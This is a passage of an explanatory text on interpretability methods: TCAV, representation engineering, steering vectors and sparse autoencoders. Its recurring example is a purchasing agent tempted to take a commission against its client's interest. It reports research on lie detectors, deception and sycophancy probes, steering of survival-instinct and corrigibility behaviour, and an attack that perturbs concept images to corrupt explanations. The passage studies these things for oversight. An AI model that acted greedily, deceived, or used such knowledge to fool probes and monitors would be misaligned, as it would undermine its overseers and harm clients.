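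The TCAV score often does not stabilise as the number of random examples grows. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, its variance stayed roughly constant. They attribute this to inputs whose derivative is close to zero. If the true derivative for a picture is 0, the estimate might be 0.1 or −0.1 with few random examples and 0.001 or −0.001 with many. The score uses only the sign of the estimate, so in both cases the picture counts fully or not at all. They therefore recommend dividing the random examples among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

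Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, advise the opposite: use all the examples to train a single CAV, and replace the all-or-nothing count with a gradual one. They divide each derivative by τ(x), the standard deviation that it would have if one repeated the training with new examples, and average the results of a smooth function:

score = average of Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal function, as in the formula for pairwise choices. If τ is 0.2 for all four zebra pictures in the example, the ratios are 0.7, 1.0, −0.8 and 1.5. The values of Φ are then 0.76, 0.84, 0.21 and 0.93, which average 0.69 instead of 0.75. Under the assumptions of Schnoor and colleagues, each value is the probability that the true derivative is positive. With a flatter version of Φ, the method has the same expected result as averaging several runs, and its variance is no higher.

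The two recommendations are compatible, because averaging over runs is the better choice for someone who keeps the original count. The gradual version takes less compute and shows which cases are doubtful. But it doesn't fully account for the size of the derivative, because with enough examples τ becomes very small and even a tiny derivative counts as almost 1. An analyst who wants to know how much a concept matters also has to report the average derivative.

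Neither method deals with the choice of concept examples. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023) partly addresses this by drawing a new subsample of concept examples, as well as random ones, for every run. The spread of the scores then also reflects how much the result depends on particular examples, but it doesn't reveal a bias that all the examples share.

### Manipulated concept pictures

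The small set of concept pictures is also a security weakness. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) altered each pixel of these pictures by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels so that the pictures' activations moved towards those of something else. They did not change the network or the pictures of zebras. They used the average derivative as their score. In one layer of InceptionV1, the score of stripes for the class "zebra" dropped from 0.90 to 0.39 when they moved the activations of the striped pictures towards those of unrelated ones. When they moved the activations of corgi pictures towards those of a honeycomb texture, corgis appeared important for recognising honeycombs.

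The attacker doesn't need to know much about the target, since altered pictures made for InceptionV1 also lowered the score of stripes in two networks with different designs, in all but one of the tested layers. Even random noise reduced the score of 0.90 to 0.62, so poor-quality concept pictures can distort a result without any attack. *GCAV* offers partial protection. In its test, an attack raised the average score of dots across layers by 62% with standard TCAV and by 43% with the global CAV. A simpler defence is to repeat the analysis with concept pictures from an independent source, which an attacker would have to alter separately.

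### What replaces the class output in a language model

TCAV applies directly to language models that are classifiers. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) uses a small set of hand-picked texts to measure how sensitive an abusive language detector is to explicit and implicit COVID-related racism. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) examines how a toxicity classifier uses sentiment. The model can also output a single number instead of a class, such as the grade in a speaking test.

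A chatbot assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary but has no output for "greedy", so the analyst has to construct a number that represents the behaviour. For example, a purchasing agent might have to choose between supplier A, who pays it a commission, and supplier B, who is better for the client. The analyst can use the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" at the point where the model names its choice. The logit of "A" alone could mislead, because if a step along the greed direction raises it by 0.2 but raises the logit of "B" by 0.5, the model becomes less likely to choose A. For longer answers, the analyst can compare the total log-probabilities of two complete replies.

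The rest of the procedure is the same, with purchasing tasks in place of the zebra pictures. In half the tasks, the supplier who pays the commission should be called B, and the subtraction should be reversed for those tasks, so that a preference for one letter isn't mistaken for greed. The analyst must also choose which token's activation to use, because a direction learned from the last token of a sentence about a greedy merchant may not mean the same thing at the token before the agent's decision. This is the text version of the problem with position in pictures.

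Researchers have done little TCAV testing on generative models. Wenkmann and Garreau used film reviews to extract CAVs from SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, but they did so to measure how much the CAVs varied. They also applied TCAV to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using the similarity between a picture and the phrase "a photo of a zebra" in place of the class output. These experiments show that the calculation works outside classifiers, but they are not evidence that it reveals anything about a chatbot's values.

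### What a score could say about a value

Suppose the greed direction scores 0.9 over 200 purchasing tasks, meaning that in 180 of them a tiny step towards greed would make the supplier who pays the commission more attractive relative to the other. A model that understands greed will predict that a greedier agent is more likely to take the commission, and this alone could produce a high score. The direction could therefore score 0.9 even if the model never acts on greed and chooses the better supplier all 200 times.

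A score is more useful for explaining choices the model does make. If the agent often takes the commission, the analyst can compare the score for greed with the scores for other possible reasons, such as eagerness to close the deal or trust in the supplier's claims. A high score for greed and scores near 0.5 for the others would support greed as an explanation, provided the CAVs are accurate and not entangled. This evidence covers only small changes to the activations that occurred. To test whether a larger change would alter the decision, researchers can use steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs.

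The comparison also covers only the reasons someone thought to test. If the agent prefers a supplier because its name resembles a well-known brand, an analyst who tests only for greed, eagerness and trust will miss this. The analyst would also need to collect examples of familiar brand names and test for that concept.

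## Reading and steering a concept with representation engineering

A TCAV score describes how an output would change if an activation moved a tiny distance along a concept direction. In representation engineering, researchers move the activation, usually by a large amount, and see what the model then writes. This is called control or, now more usually, steering. The other half of representation engineering is reading, which scores activations along a concept direction.

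### From contrasting prompts to a score

Zou and colleagues named their reading procedure linear artificial tomography, after brain scans. It starts with prompts that bring out different amounts of the concept. If the concept is something the model can judge, such as how pleasant a situation is, each prompt describes a situation and asks how much of the concept it contains. Accuracy fell sharply when Zou and colleagues left out the question and used the descriptions alone. If the concept is something the model does, such as being honest, the prompts come in pairs that differ only in an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

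The researchers then choose a layer and record its activations. For a judgement, Zou and colleagues normally used the activations at the last token before the answer, since the model predicts its answer from there. For honesty, they used those at every token of the reply, because the model has to follow the instruction each time it produces a new token.

Subtracting one activation in a pair from the other cancels whatever the two prompts share. Suppose three pairs give the differences (2, 0.5), (1.5, −0.5) and (2.5, 0). Their average is (2, 0), which is the difference in means. The second numbers came from accidents of the individual pairs, and averaging cancels them out. Scaling the average to length 1 gives the concept direction, (1, 0).

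Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis (PCA) instead, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average, but here the average is the concept direction. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), which vary most along (0.71, 0.71), 45 degrees from the correct direction, (1, 0). Zou and colleagues avoided this by reversing the sign of every other difference. Reversing the second difference here brings PCA's result within 5 degrees of (1, 0). PCA doesn't determine which end of the line means more of the concept, so a few labelled examples are still needed for that. Zou and colleagues also used them to choose the layer.

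The score of a new activation is its dot product with the direction. For the activation (1.2, 3), this is 1.2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1.2. Interpreting the score requires comparing it with the scores of activations known to have or lack the concept. If those without the concept average 0.5 and those with it average 2.5, the midpoint is 1.5, and a score of 1.2 falls below it, on the side without the concept.

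### Changing the activation

Steering the same activation by 4 gives (1.2, 3) + 4 × (1, 0) = (5.2, 3), and the later layers compute from the new vector. Subtracting 4 gives (−2.8, 3). Projecting out the direction removes the activation's entire component along it, leaving (0, 3). Addition tests whether more of the concept changes the output, while projection tests whether the output depended on the amount already present. Zero is not always neutral, though. If activations without the concept averaged 6 along the direction, setting this component to 0 would push the activation far outside the usual range, and setting it to 6 would be safer.

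Steering strength needs a unit, such as the typical gap between activations with the concept and those without it. In the example, this gap is 2, so a step of 4 is twice the gap. It takes the activation to 5.2, well past the 2.5 that is typical of examples with the concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measure strength in these gaps to compare directions from different layers and methods fairly.

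### The honesty experiments of 2023

Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, saying what is true, from honesty, saying what one believes. They tested LLaMA-2 chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The standard test takes the answer the model assigns the highest probability, and the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was right 29.9% of the time. When the researchers instead took the answer that scored highest along a truthfulness direction, accuracy rose to between 65.9% and 69.8%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. They concluded that the model often represented the right answer internally but gave a different one, which they call dishonesty.

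The results don't fully support that conclusion. When the researchers asked the same model to rate how true each answer was, accuracy rose to 59.2%, so most of the gap comes from how the question is asked. For the 13-billion-parameter model, asking for ratings gave 50.3% accuracy and the three directions gave 49.6–54.2%. A model may also assign a high probability to a popular misconception just because it is predicting what people tend to write.

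The honesty direction is a better test of lying. Zou and colleagues derived it from true statements that the model processed under an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and it distinguished held-out examples with more than 90% accuracy. They built a lie detector from the scores in 20 middle layers. In one scenario, the model plays a student who got a D−, has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must report the grade. The detector responded strongly when the model said it would claim a B+, but it also responded when the model only discussed the consequences of lying. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless reply. Both directions seem to respond to mentions of an act as well as to the act itself.

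Adding the honesty direction made a model name the highest mountain correctly after a prompt had told it to lie, and subtracting it made a model answer an ordinary question falsely. One fixed direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA modestly, from 31.0% to 34.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.9% to 42.4% in the 13-billion-parameter one. Zou and colleagues reached 47.9% and 54.0% by running each question with an instruction to be truthful and again with an instruction to be untruthful, then computing a new difference for that question. This more than tripled the computation required. Most of the improvement therefore came from tailoring the change to each question.

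### Contrastive activation addition

A simpler method soon became standard. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built pairs of prompts from multiple-choice questions. The prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The direction is the average difference between the activations at that letter. If the target answer is A in half the questions and B in the rest, the effects of the letters themselves cancel out. The researchers then add a multiple of the direction to the activations at every token after the user's prompt. Subtracting averages in the same way also produces persona vectors, for character traits, and some value vectors, for values such as justice.

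Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of answers that accept correction from developers was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the direction added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For answers that express a survival instinct, the figures were 0.35, 0.63 and 0.28. Steering also worked on top of a system prompt that already asked for the behaviour. But adding the direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, slightly lowered the probability of sycophantic answers, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

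The directions came from single letters, but they also affected free text. GPT-4 rated the 7-billion-parameter model's replies on a ten-point scale for willingness to accept correction, and adding the direction raised the average from 2.82 to 4.70.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the larger one. The best layer for steering need not be the best for reading. Bajwa and Poesio compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Sycophancy was easiest to read at layer 19 and awareness of high stakes at layer 20, but both were easiest to steer at layers 6 to 10. For deception, the best layer for both reading and steering was around layer 12. A plausible reason for the gap is that the model has already used the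 information by the layer where it is easiest to read. Panickssery and colleagues suggest this to explain why their directions suddenly lost much of their effect around layer 17.

Which tokens are best to probe depends on how the examples differ. In Bajwa and Poesio's data, a sycophantic reply differs from a candid one mainly in its last word, and probes on the last token worked best. Whether a conversation has high stakes depends on the whole conversation, and a probe that averaged its scores over every token ranked a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one 77% of the time, compared with 69% for probes on the last token.

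Large steering steps damage the text, so researchers look for the smallest one that works. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates the step separately for each activation, as the smallest change that makes a linear probe assign the concept a chosen probability. It does not steer the last five layers, because doing so tended to make the text less fluent. Both this paper and *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) add a gate that switches steering off when the input is unrelated to the value being steered.

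### When steering fails or reverses

Average results can hide large differences in how steering affects individual questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured the margin, which is the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to the margins and used its slope as the steerability. For example, if the margin is −1, 0 and 1 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 1. If a second question has a steerability of −0.6, the average is 0.2, which looks like a weak success even though steering backfired on one of the two questions.

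Every behaviour had some questions with a negative slope, and in several datasets almost half the questions did. The answer format partly explains this. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters and the words "Yes" and "No" when they built the directions, but some behaviours were still much easier to steer when the target answer was, say, B. Balancing the data can't correct this, because the bias is in how strongly the model responds to steering, not in which answer it prefers beforehand.

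Tan and colleagues also tested directions from the original prompts on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts generally remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The behaviours that were easy or hard to steer were similar in the two models, which suggests that steerability depends a lot on the behaviour and its examples. But directions transferred less well when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use steering to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

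Later work can partly predict these failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that steering is more reliable when the differences for individual pairs point the same way as their average. In the worked example, the differences have cosine similarities of 0.97, 0.95 and 1 with their average, (2, 0), so they agree closely. Two pairs with differences (2, 5) and (2, −5) also average to (2, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.37 with it, so the direction describes neither pair well. Steering also tends to be more reliable when activations with and without the behaviour are clearly separated.

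*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) confirms across several model families that separation correlates with steerability, but it does not show causation and covers only contrastive activation addition. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines individual failures. In the most common kind, which made up 30–90% of failures depending on the concept family, the prompt's activation already pointed away from the concept. The paper interprets this as the model not encoding the concept for that prompt. If so, a better direction would not help.

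The result can also depend on what one measures. Bajwa and Poesio gave a model a low-stakes conversation and asked it a yes-or-no question about whether the stakes were high. Steering the conversation's activations by two gaps shifted the answer by 1.34 times the normal difference between low- and high-stakes conversations. But when the model wrote replies under the same steering, another model's rating of how strongly they showed high stakes rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. For sycophancy, the two measures moved in opposite directions at one steering strength. The exact numbers are uncertain because the ratings cover only 24 replies per setting and come from a single model that nobody checked against human raters. Still, a change in how a model describes a situation is weak evidence that its behavior has changed.

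### How to test a direction

Testing usually starts with predicting held-out examples, which should differ from the training examples in more than wording. Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probes perfectly separated new examples of the kind used in training, but on stories in which a character has an incentive to lie, the best score was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A direction that predicts a concept well may have no effect on the model's output. Zou and colleagues compared ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how good a situation is for the people in it. Logistic regression, a common linear probe, predicted utility best, but strengthening or weakening its direction changed the model's text little or not at all. Bajwa and Poesio found similarly that, for deception and high stakes, logistic regression was better for reading and the difference in means was better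 for steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, possibly because averaging over whole replies had diluted the one word that differed. Adding a direction more strongly should also increase its effect, and subtracting it should reverse the effect, although subtraction is uninformative if the model shows none of the behaviour to begin with.

Removing the direction tests whether the model depends on it. In the utility experiment, a direction taken from the difference between two prompts predicted and steered well, but projecting it out did not noticeably reduce accuracy, so the model could evidently get the information elsewhere. The direction given by the difference in means did best across prediction, steering and removal. Zou and colleagues also propose a recovery test, in which researchers remove the concept completely, put back only the direction and check whether performance returns.

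Any large enough change to an activation may alter the output, so researchers need to compare a direction with others of the same length. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show why random directions are not enough. They gave models ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then added a direction meant to restore the task. For translation from English to Spanish in a Llama model, the direction achieved 82% of the effect of a reference intervention, and no other direction of equal length exceeded 9%. For changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model, the intended direction achieved 54% and a random direction 18%, but three other directions, including one for a different task, achieved 61–67%. Comparing the intended direction only with the random one would have made it look specific to the task. Tests of a greed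 direction should therefore include directions for related concepts, such as ambition or unfairness.

Finally, steering should leave the rest of the model's abilities intact. Panickssery and colleagues checked this with 570 general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. The loss is small in most cases, but a drop of six points would matter in a product. Fluency can fail much more abruptly. When Bajwa and Poesio used the difference in means to steer towards sycophancy on maths questions, coherence was 9.2 out of 10 at a strength of half a gap, 4.2 at one gap and 1 at two. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains such losses by supposing that a model's activations normally stay close to a curved surface, and that moving far enough in a straight line takes them off it.

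### Causing a behaviour and normally producing it

Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but the model may ordinarily produce that behaviour in another way.

Shih and colleagues tested this with the same two tasks. They measured how much the activation at the chosen layer differed between a prompt with correct examples and one with shuffled examples. The effective steering directions were 77 times as long as this difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. For reference, the researchers replaced the last token's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer with those from the correct prompt, which produced the right answer on all 64 prompts. Steering directions shortened to the length of the measured difference achieved less than 2% of this effect. Replacing the activation at the chosen layer alone also did almost nothing.

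These results cover one task, one layer and one token position per model, which the researchers had selected because steering worked well there. The natural activation may have failed because the model spreads the information over several tokens or layers. If so, a natural-sized step along a good direction would fail as well. The experiment does rule out the common interpretation that steering puts the model into the state it would normally have at that point.

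For a stronger test, Shih and colleagues trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the internal representation of one written state, without changing the text, and checked what the model wrote next. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards a fixed answer. The equivalent test for a greed direction is to reverse which supplier pays the commission. If the steered agent switches suppliers, the edit acts through the payoffs. If it keeps choosing supplier A, steering has probably only made "A" more likely.

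*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that almost certainly no prompt could produce exactly the same activation as steering does. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because prompts can be listed one by one while activations vary continuously, so even a tiny, harmless change to an activation would usually give one that no prompt produces exactly. The distance between steered and natural activations matters more, and Shih and colleagues' measurements are more informative about that.

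One proposed fix is to steer along the shape that natural activations form. On the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts through the inside of the circle, where there are no days. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns such curved shapes from the activations and steers along them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes related methods, including one that steers in a transformed space and maps the result back. Staying close to natural activations makes an experiment easier to interpret, but does not show that the model takes that path without intervention.

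### What steering can say about a value

Suppose a purchasing agent always chooses the best supplier for its client, but adding the greed direction makes it take the commission instead. If related directions of equal length don't have this effect, the agent's concept of greed can cause a greedy choice. However, like a high TCAV score, this result is possible in any model that has a concept of greed, whatever its values.

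If the agent already takes the commission, removing the greed direction is more informative. Researchers can set the activation's component along that direction to its average in neutral tasks. If the agent then chooses the better supplier, but still takes the commission when directions for ambition or trust in the supplier are removed instead, greed probably contributed to the original decision. Researchers would also need to see the effect in other tasks before concluding much about whether greed is a value the agent holds.

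Interactive tests come closer to this than questions about a value do. Zou and colleagues trained small additions to LLaMA-2 models to shift their activations away from immorality and power-seeking, then had the models play text-based games. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average power score fell from 105.4 to 99.9 and the immorality score from 96.6 to 92.4, with no loss of reward in the games. Training in the opposite direction raised the power score by only 0.1. The intervention changed behaviour over many decisions, but only slightly, and the results do not explain why the unmodified model scored as it did on power.

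Reading also cannot show which of two values takes priority. A score of 3 for honesty and 2 for greed does not mean that honesty is stronger, because the two directions have no common unit. Dividing each score by the gap between examples with and without the concept does not solve this, because the size of the gap depends on how extreme those examples were. Researchers have to test which value takes priority by giving the model a choice in which honesty costs money.

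## Finding unnamed concepts with sparse autoencoders

TCAV and representation engineering start from a concept that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder can help find concepts the analyst hadn't listed, such as familiar brand names that might influence a purchasing agent.

### Rebuilding an activation from a few latents

Researchers train an SAE on activations recorded from the network they want to study, and the network itself stays as it is. The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths, one for each latent:

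zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the encoder vector of latent i, and the number bᵢ determines how large the dot product must be before the latent becomes active. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant vector c:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Training adjusts all these vectors and constants to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

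loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the total strength of the latents multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. Without the penalty, the SAE could make good copies by using thousands of latents at once, and nobody could interpret them. The directions have length 1 because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

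For example, a sparse autoencoder with three latents might receive the activation (3, 1). The latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), their encoder vectors are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 1.414), and all the constants are zero. The activation's dot products with the encoder vectors are 2, −2 and 1.414, and the ReLU changes the −2 to zero. The decoder then adds 2 × (1, 0) and 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707), which gives the original activation, (3, 1).

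### What the penalty prefers

Strengths of 3 and 1 on the first two latents would also have produced a perfect copy, but they add up to 4, whereas 2 and 1.414 add up to 3.414. The penalty is therefore lower for the version with the diagonal direction. Suppose the network stores greed along (1, 0) and merchants along (0, 1). The correct description of the activation is then "greed 3, merchants 1", but the SAE gives "greed 2, greedy merchants 1.414". The loss can't correct this because it doesn't depend on what the network does with the activation.

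The greed latent may stay inactive in some texts that involve greed. If greed and merchants are both present with strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). Reconstructing it with two separate latents would incur a sparsity penalty of 2, but the diagonal latent can reconstruct it alone with a penalty of 1.414. Anyone using the greed latent as a detector would then miss greedy merchants, even though the network represents their greed. David Chanin and colleagues studied this problem, called absorption, in *A Is for Absorption* (2025).

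They also studied splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one concept among several latents. It might have separate latents for greedy merchants, greedy heirs and office politics instead of a single latent for greed. The number of greed latents therefore depends partly on the SAE's size, so it is poor evidence of how many concepts of greed the model has.

Several variants change how the SAE limits the number of active latents. TopK keeps the k strongest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and sets any strength below it to zero. A Matryoshka SAE instead trains nested sets of latents, and each smaller set must rebuild the activation on its own. None of these variants guarantees that the SAE will find the correct parts. In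 the first example, both solutions use two latents, so TopK with k = 2 allows either.

### From a latent to a label

The best-known demonstration of the workflow is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Earlier work at Anthropic had used a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether SAEs would work on a large one. The researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released in March 2024. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts.

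On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance was therefore missing, and a concept could be in the missing part. Many latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with roughly 12 million working latents.

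After training an SAE, researchers look for the texts that activate a latent most strongly. For one latent in the largest SAE, almost all of these texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent also responded more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions, so researchers need to check examples from the whole range of activation strengths. Another latent responded to transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. The latents also responded to relevant pictures, although the SAEs had been trained only on text.

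The researcher, or more often a language model, then writes a label and tests it on new text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version of this test. One model writes a short description from up to 15 of the strongest examples. Another model reads the description and predicts which of 100 new passages activate the latent. Fifty of them do, and the other 50 are random passages that do not. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing would give 0.5.

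This test can miss a label that is too broad. If a latent responds only to greedy merchants and its label is "greed", the label fits all 50 active passages and almost none of the random ones, so it could get a perfect score. The mistake would show only if the random passages included greedy heirs or bankers. Splitting and absorption produce this kind of latent, so researchers should write some difficult passages themselves, including ones about generous merchants.

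The final step is to clamp the latent, a form of steering that fixes its strength at a chosen value while the model runs. Raising a latent from 0.5 to 5 adds 4.5 times its direction to the activation, and lowering it to 0 subtracts everything it contributed. In the first example, setting the latent for greedy merchants to 0 subtracts (1, 1) from (3, 1) and leaves (2, 0). If the network stores greed and merchants separately, this removes merchants completely and a third of the greed, which is hard to predict from the label.

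Templeton and colleagues reported latents that responded to abstract concepts and caused related behaviour when the researchers changed them. Some concerned lying, deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. The researchers warned against reading too much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A latent for power-seeking is at most evidence of a value concept. Some latents responded both to examples of something and to discussion of it, such as code with security flaws and a general passage about such flaws. If a similar latent for greed becomes active while an agent chooses a supplier, the agent may be acting greedily, or it may be considering whether the supplier is greedy.

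### Labels that fail when researchers steer

A label based on the texts that activate a latent predicts when the latent will be active, but it may not predict the effect of changing the latent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* by varying the steering strength instead of testing a single value.

The researchers' clearest case is a latent in Gemma-2-2B-it, a small chat model. The latent activated most strongly on passages in which the model explains that it is an AI and compares itself with humans. Without steering, 97.2% of the model's replies to introspective questions contained such a disclaimer. When the researchers subtracted the latent's direction, scaled to about a quarter of the typical length of an activation, this fell to 61.1%, as the latent's label would suggest. But the share of replies in which the model spoke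 as "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100%, which the label gave no reason to expect. The text remained fluent and varied.

Adding the direction of a similar latent in the small model Qwen3-1.7B made disclaimers less common rather than more common, reducing them from 87.5% of replies to 34.4%, and the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher. This case is weaker because most of the text was damaged. Only 12 of 96 steered replies were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, although the usual automatic check for broken text flagged none of the steered replies. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened the 50 Qwen latents most associated with introspective replies and found no further case in which the text stayed coherent. Their results show that an otherwise good label can fail to describe a latent's causal effect, but they give little idea of how often this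 happens.

They also found latents that mattered only in combination. Suppressing any one of three Qwen latents at a moderate strength did not disrupt recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. When the researchers suppressed all three, 7 of 72 replies kept the form of the answer but filled it with meaningless codes. When the researchers suppressed other groups of three latents, chosen to produce a change of the same size, none of 360 replies did this. A clamping test on a single latent can therefore underestimate its contribution, because other latents may substitute for it. If an agent still takes the commission after someone sets its greed latent to zero, another latent for a narrower kind of greed could be responsible.

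Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared the SAEs' interpretability scores with how well their latents steered the models. A language model rated whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if interpretability and steering were unrelated.

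Wang and colleagues suspected that many latents have little influence on the output, so they selected those that most changed how confident the model was about its next token. This improved steering by 52.52% on average over the best earlier selection method, but among the selected latents, steering performance no longer correlated with interpretability. Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour should therefore choose latents by their measured effects, but to understand a latent they also need to examine when it is active.

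### Different runs and untrained networks

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random numbers it starts training from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets these numbers. For one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 latents appeared in both runs. They saw the same problem in three language models and several types of SAE. Older SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty varied less between seeds than the newer TopK type, even when the researchers held the number of active latents constant.

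This makes it difficult to treat the latents as a list of the model's true features. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing them as one useful way to divide up the activations. A latent that appears in only one run may still respond to something real, since two SAEs can divide the same activations differently, as in the example with greed and merchants. But the lack of a latent for greed in one SAE is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent greed, because another run might find one.

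A more basic worry is that latents can be interpretable even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In many settings, latents from the copies and the trained models received similar interpretability scores, though the gap was larger for the smallest models than for the largest. As a control, the researchers replaced the vector for every token with fresh random numbers each time the token occurred, and the scores fell to about chance.

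One possible explanation is that a network with random weights still gives each word a consistent vector, and most words are rare. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "serendipitous" even if the network has learned nothing about its meaning. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. A greed latent that responds only to "greed", "greedy" and "greedily" could therefore have come from an untrained network.

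### Known features and partly random SAEs

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare the latents with. Korznikov and colleagues therefore created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and set its sparsity to the correct value, which researchers working with a real model cannot do.

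In the more realistic version of the experiment, some features were common and many were rare. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones. This makes sense because the loss is averaged over all activations, so representing a rare feature reduces it only slightly. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

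These features occurred independently, unlike those of a real network. On a separate artificial benchmark with related features, TopK again matched the true directions best. But its advantage may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues found no sign that TopK did better there than the other types when compared with random baselines.

For these baselines, they trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but kept part of each one random. One version had fixed random decoder directions and could learn only when to use them. Another had fixed random encoder vectors, so training could change the decoder directions and the thresholds but not the pattern each latent responded to. In a third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B.

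| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

The comparison is less damaging to SAEs than the table suggests. The right-hand column combines results from different baselines. The version with nearly random directions did best on explained variance and editing, and the one with completely random directions did best on detecting a concept. Each version also learned a good deal. With completely random decoder directions, the encoder could still learn when a concept is present, which is all the detection test needs, but this version scored only 0.55–0.59 on editing,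 where the directions matter.

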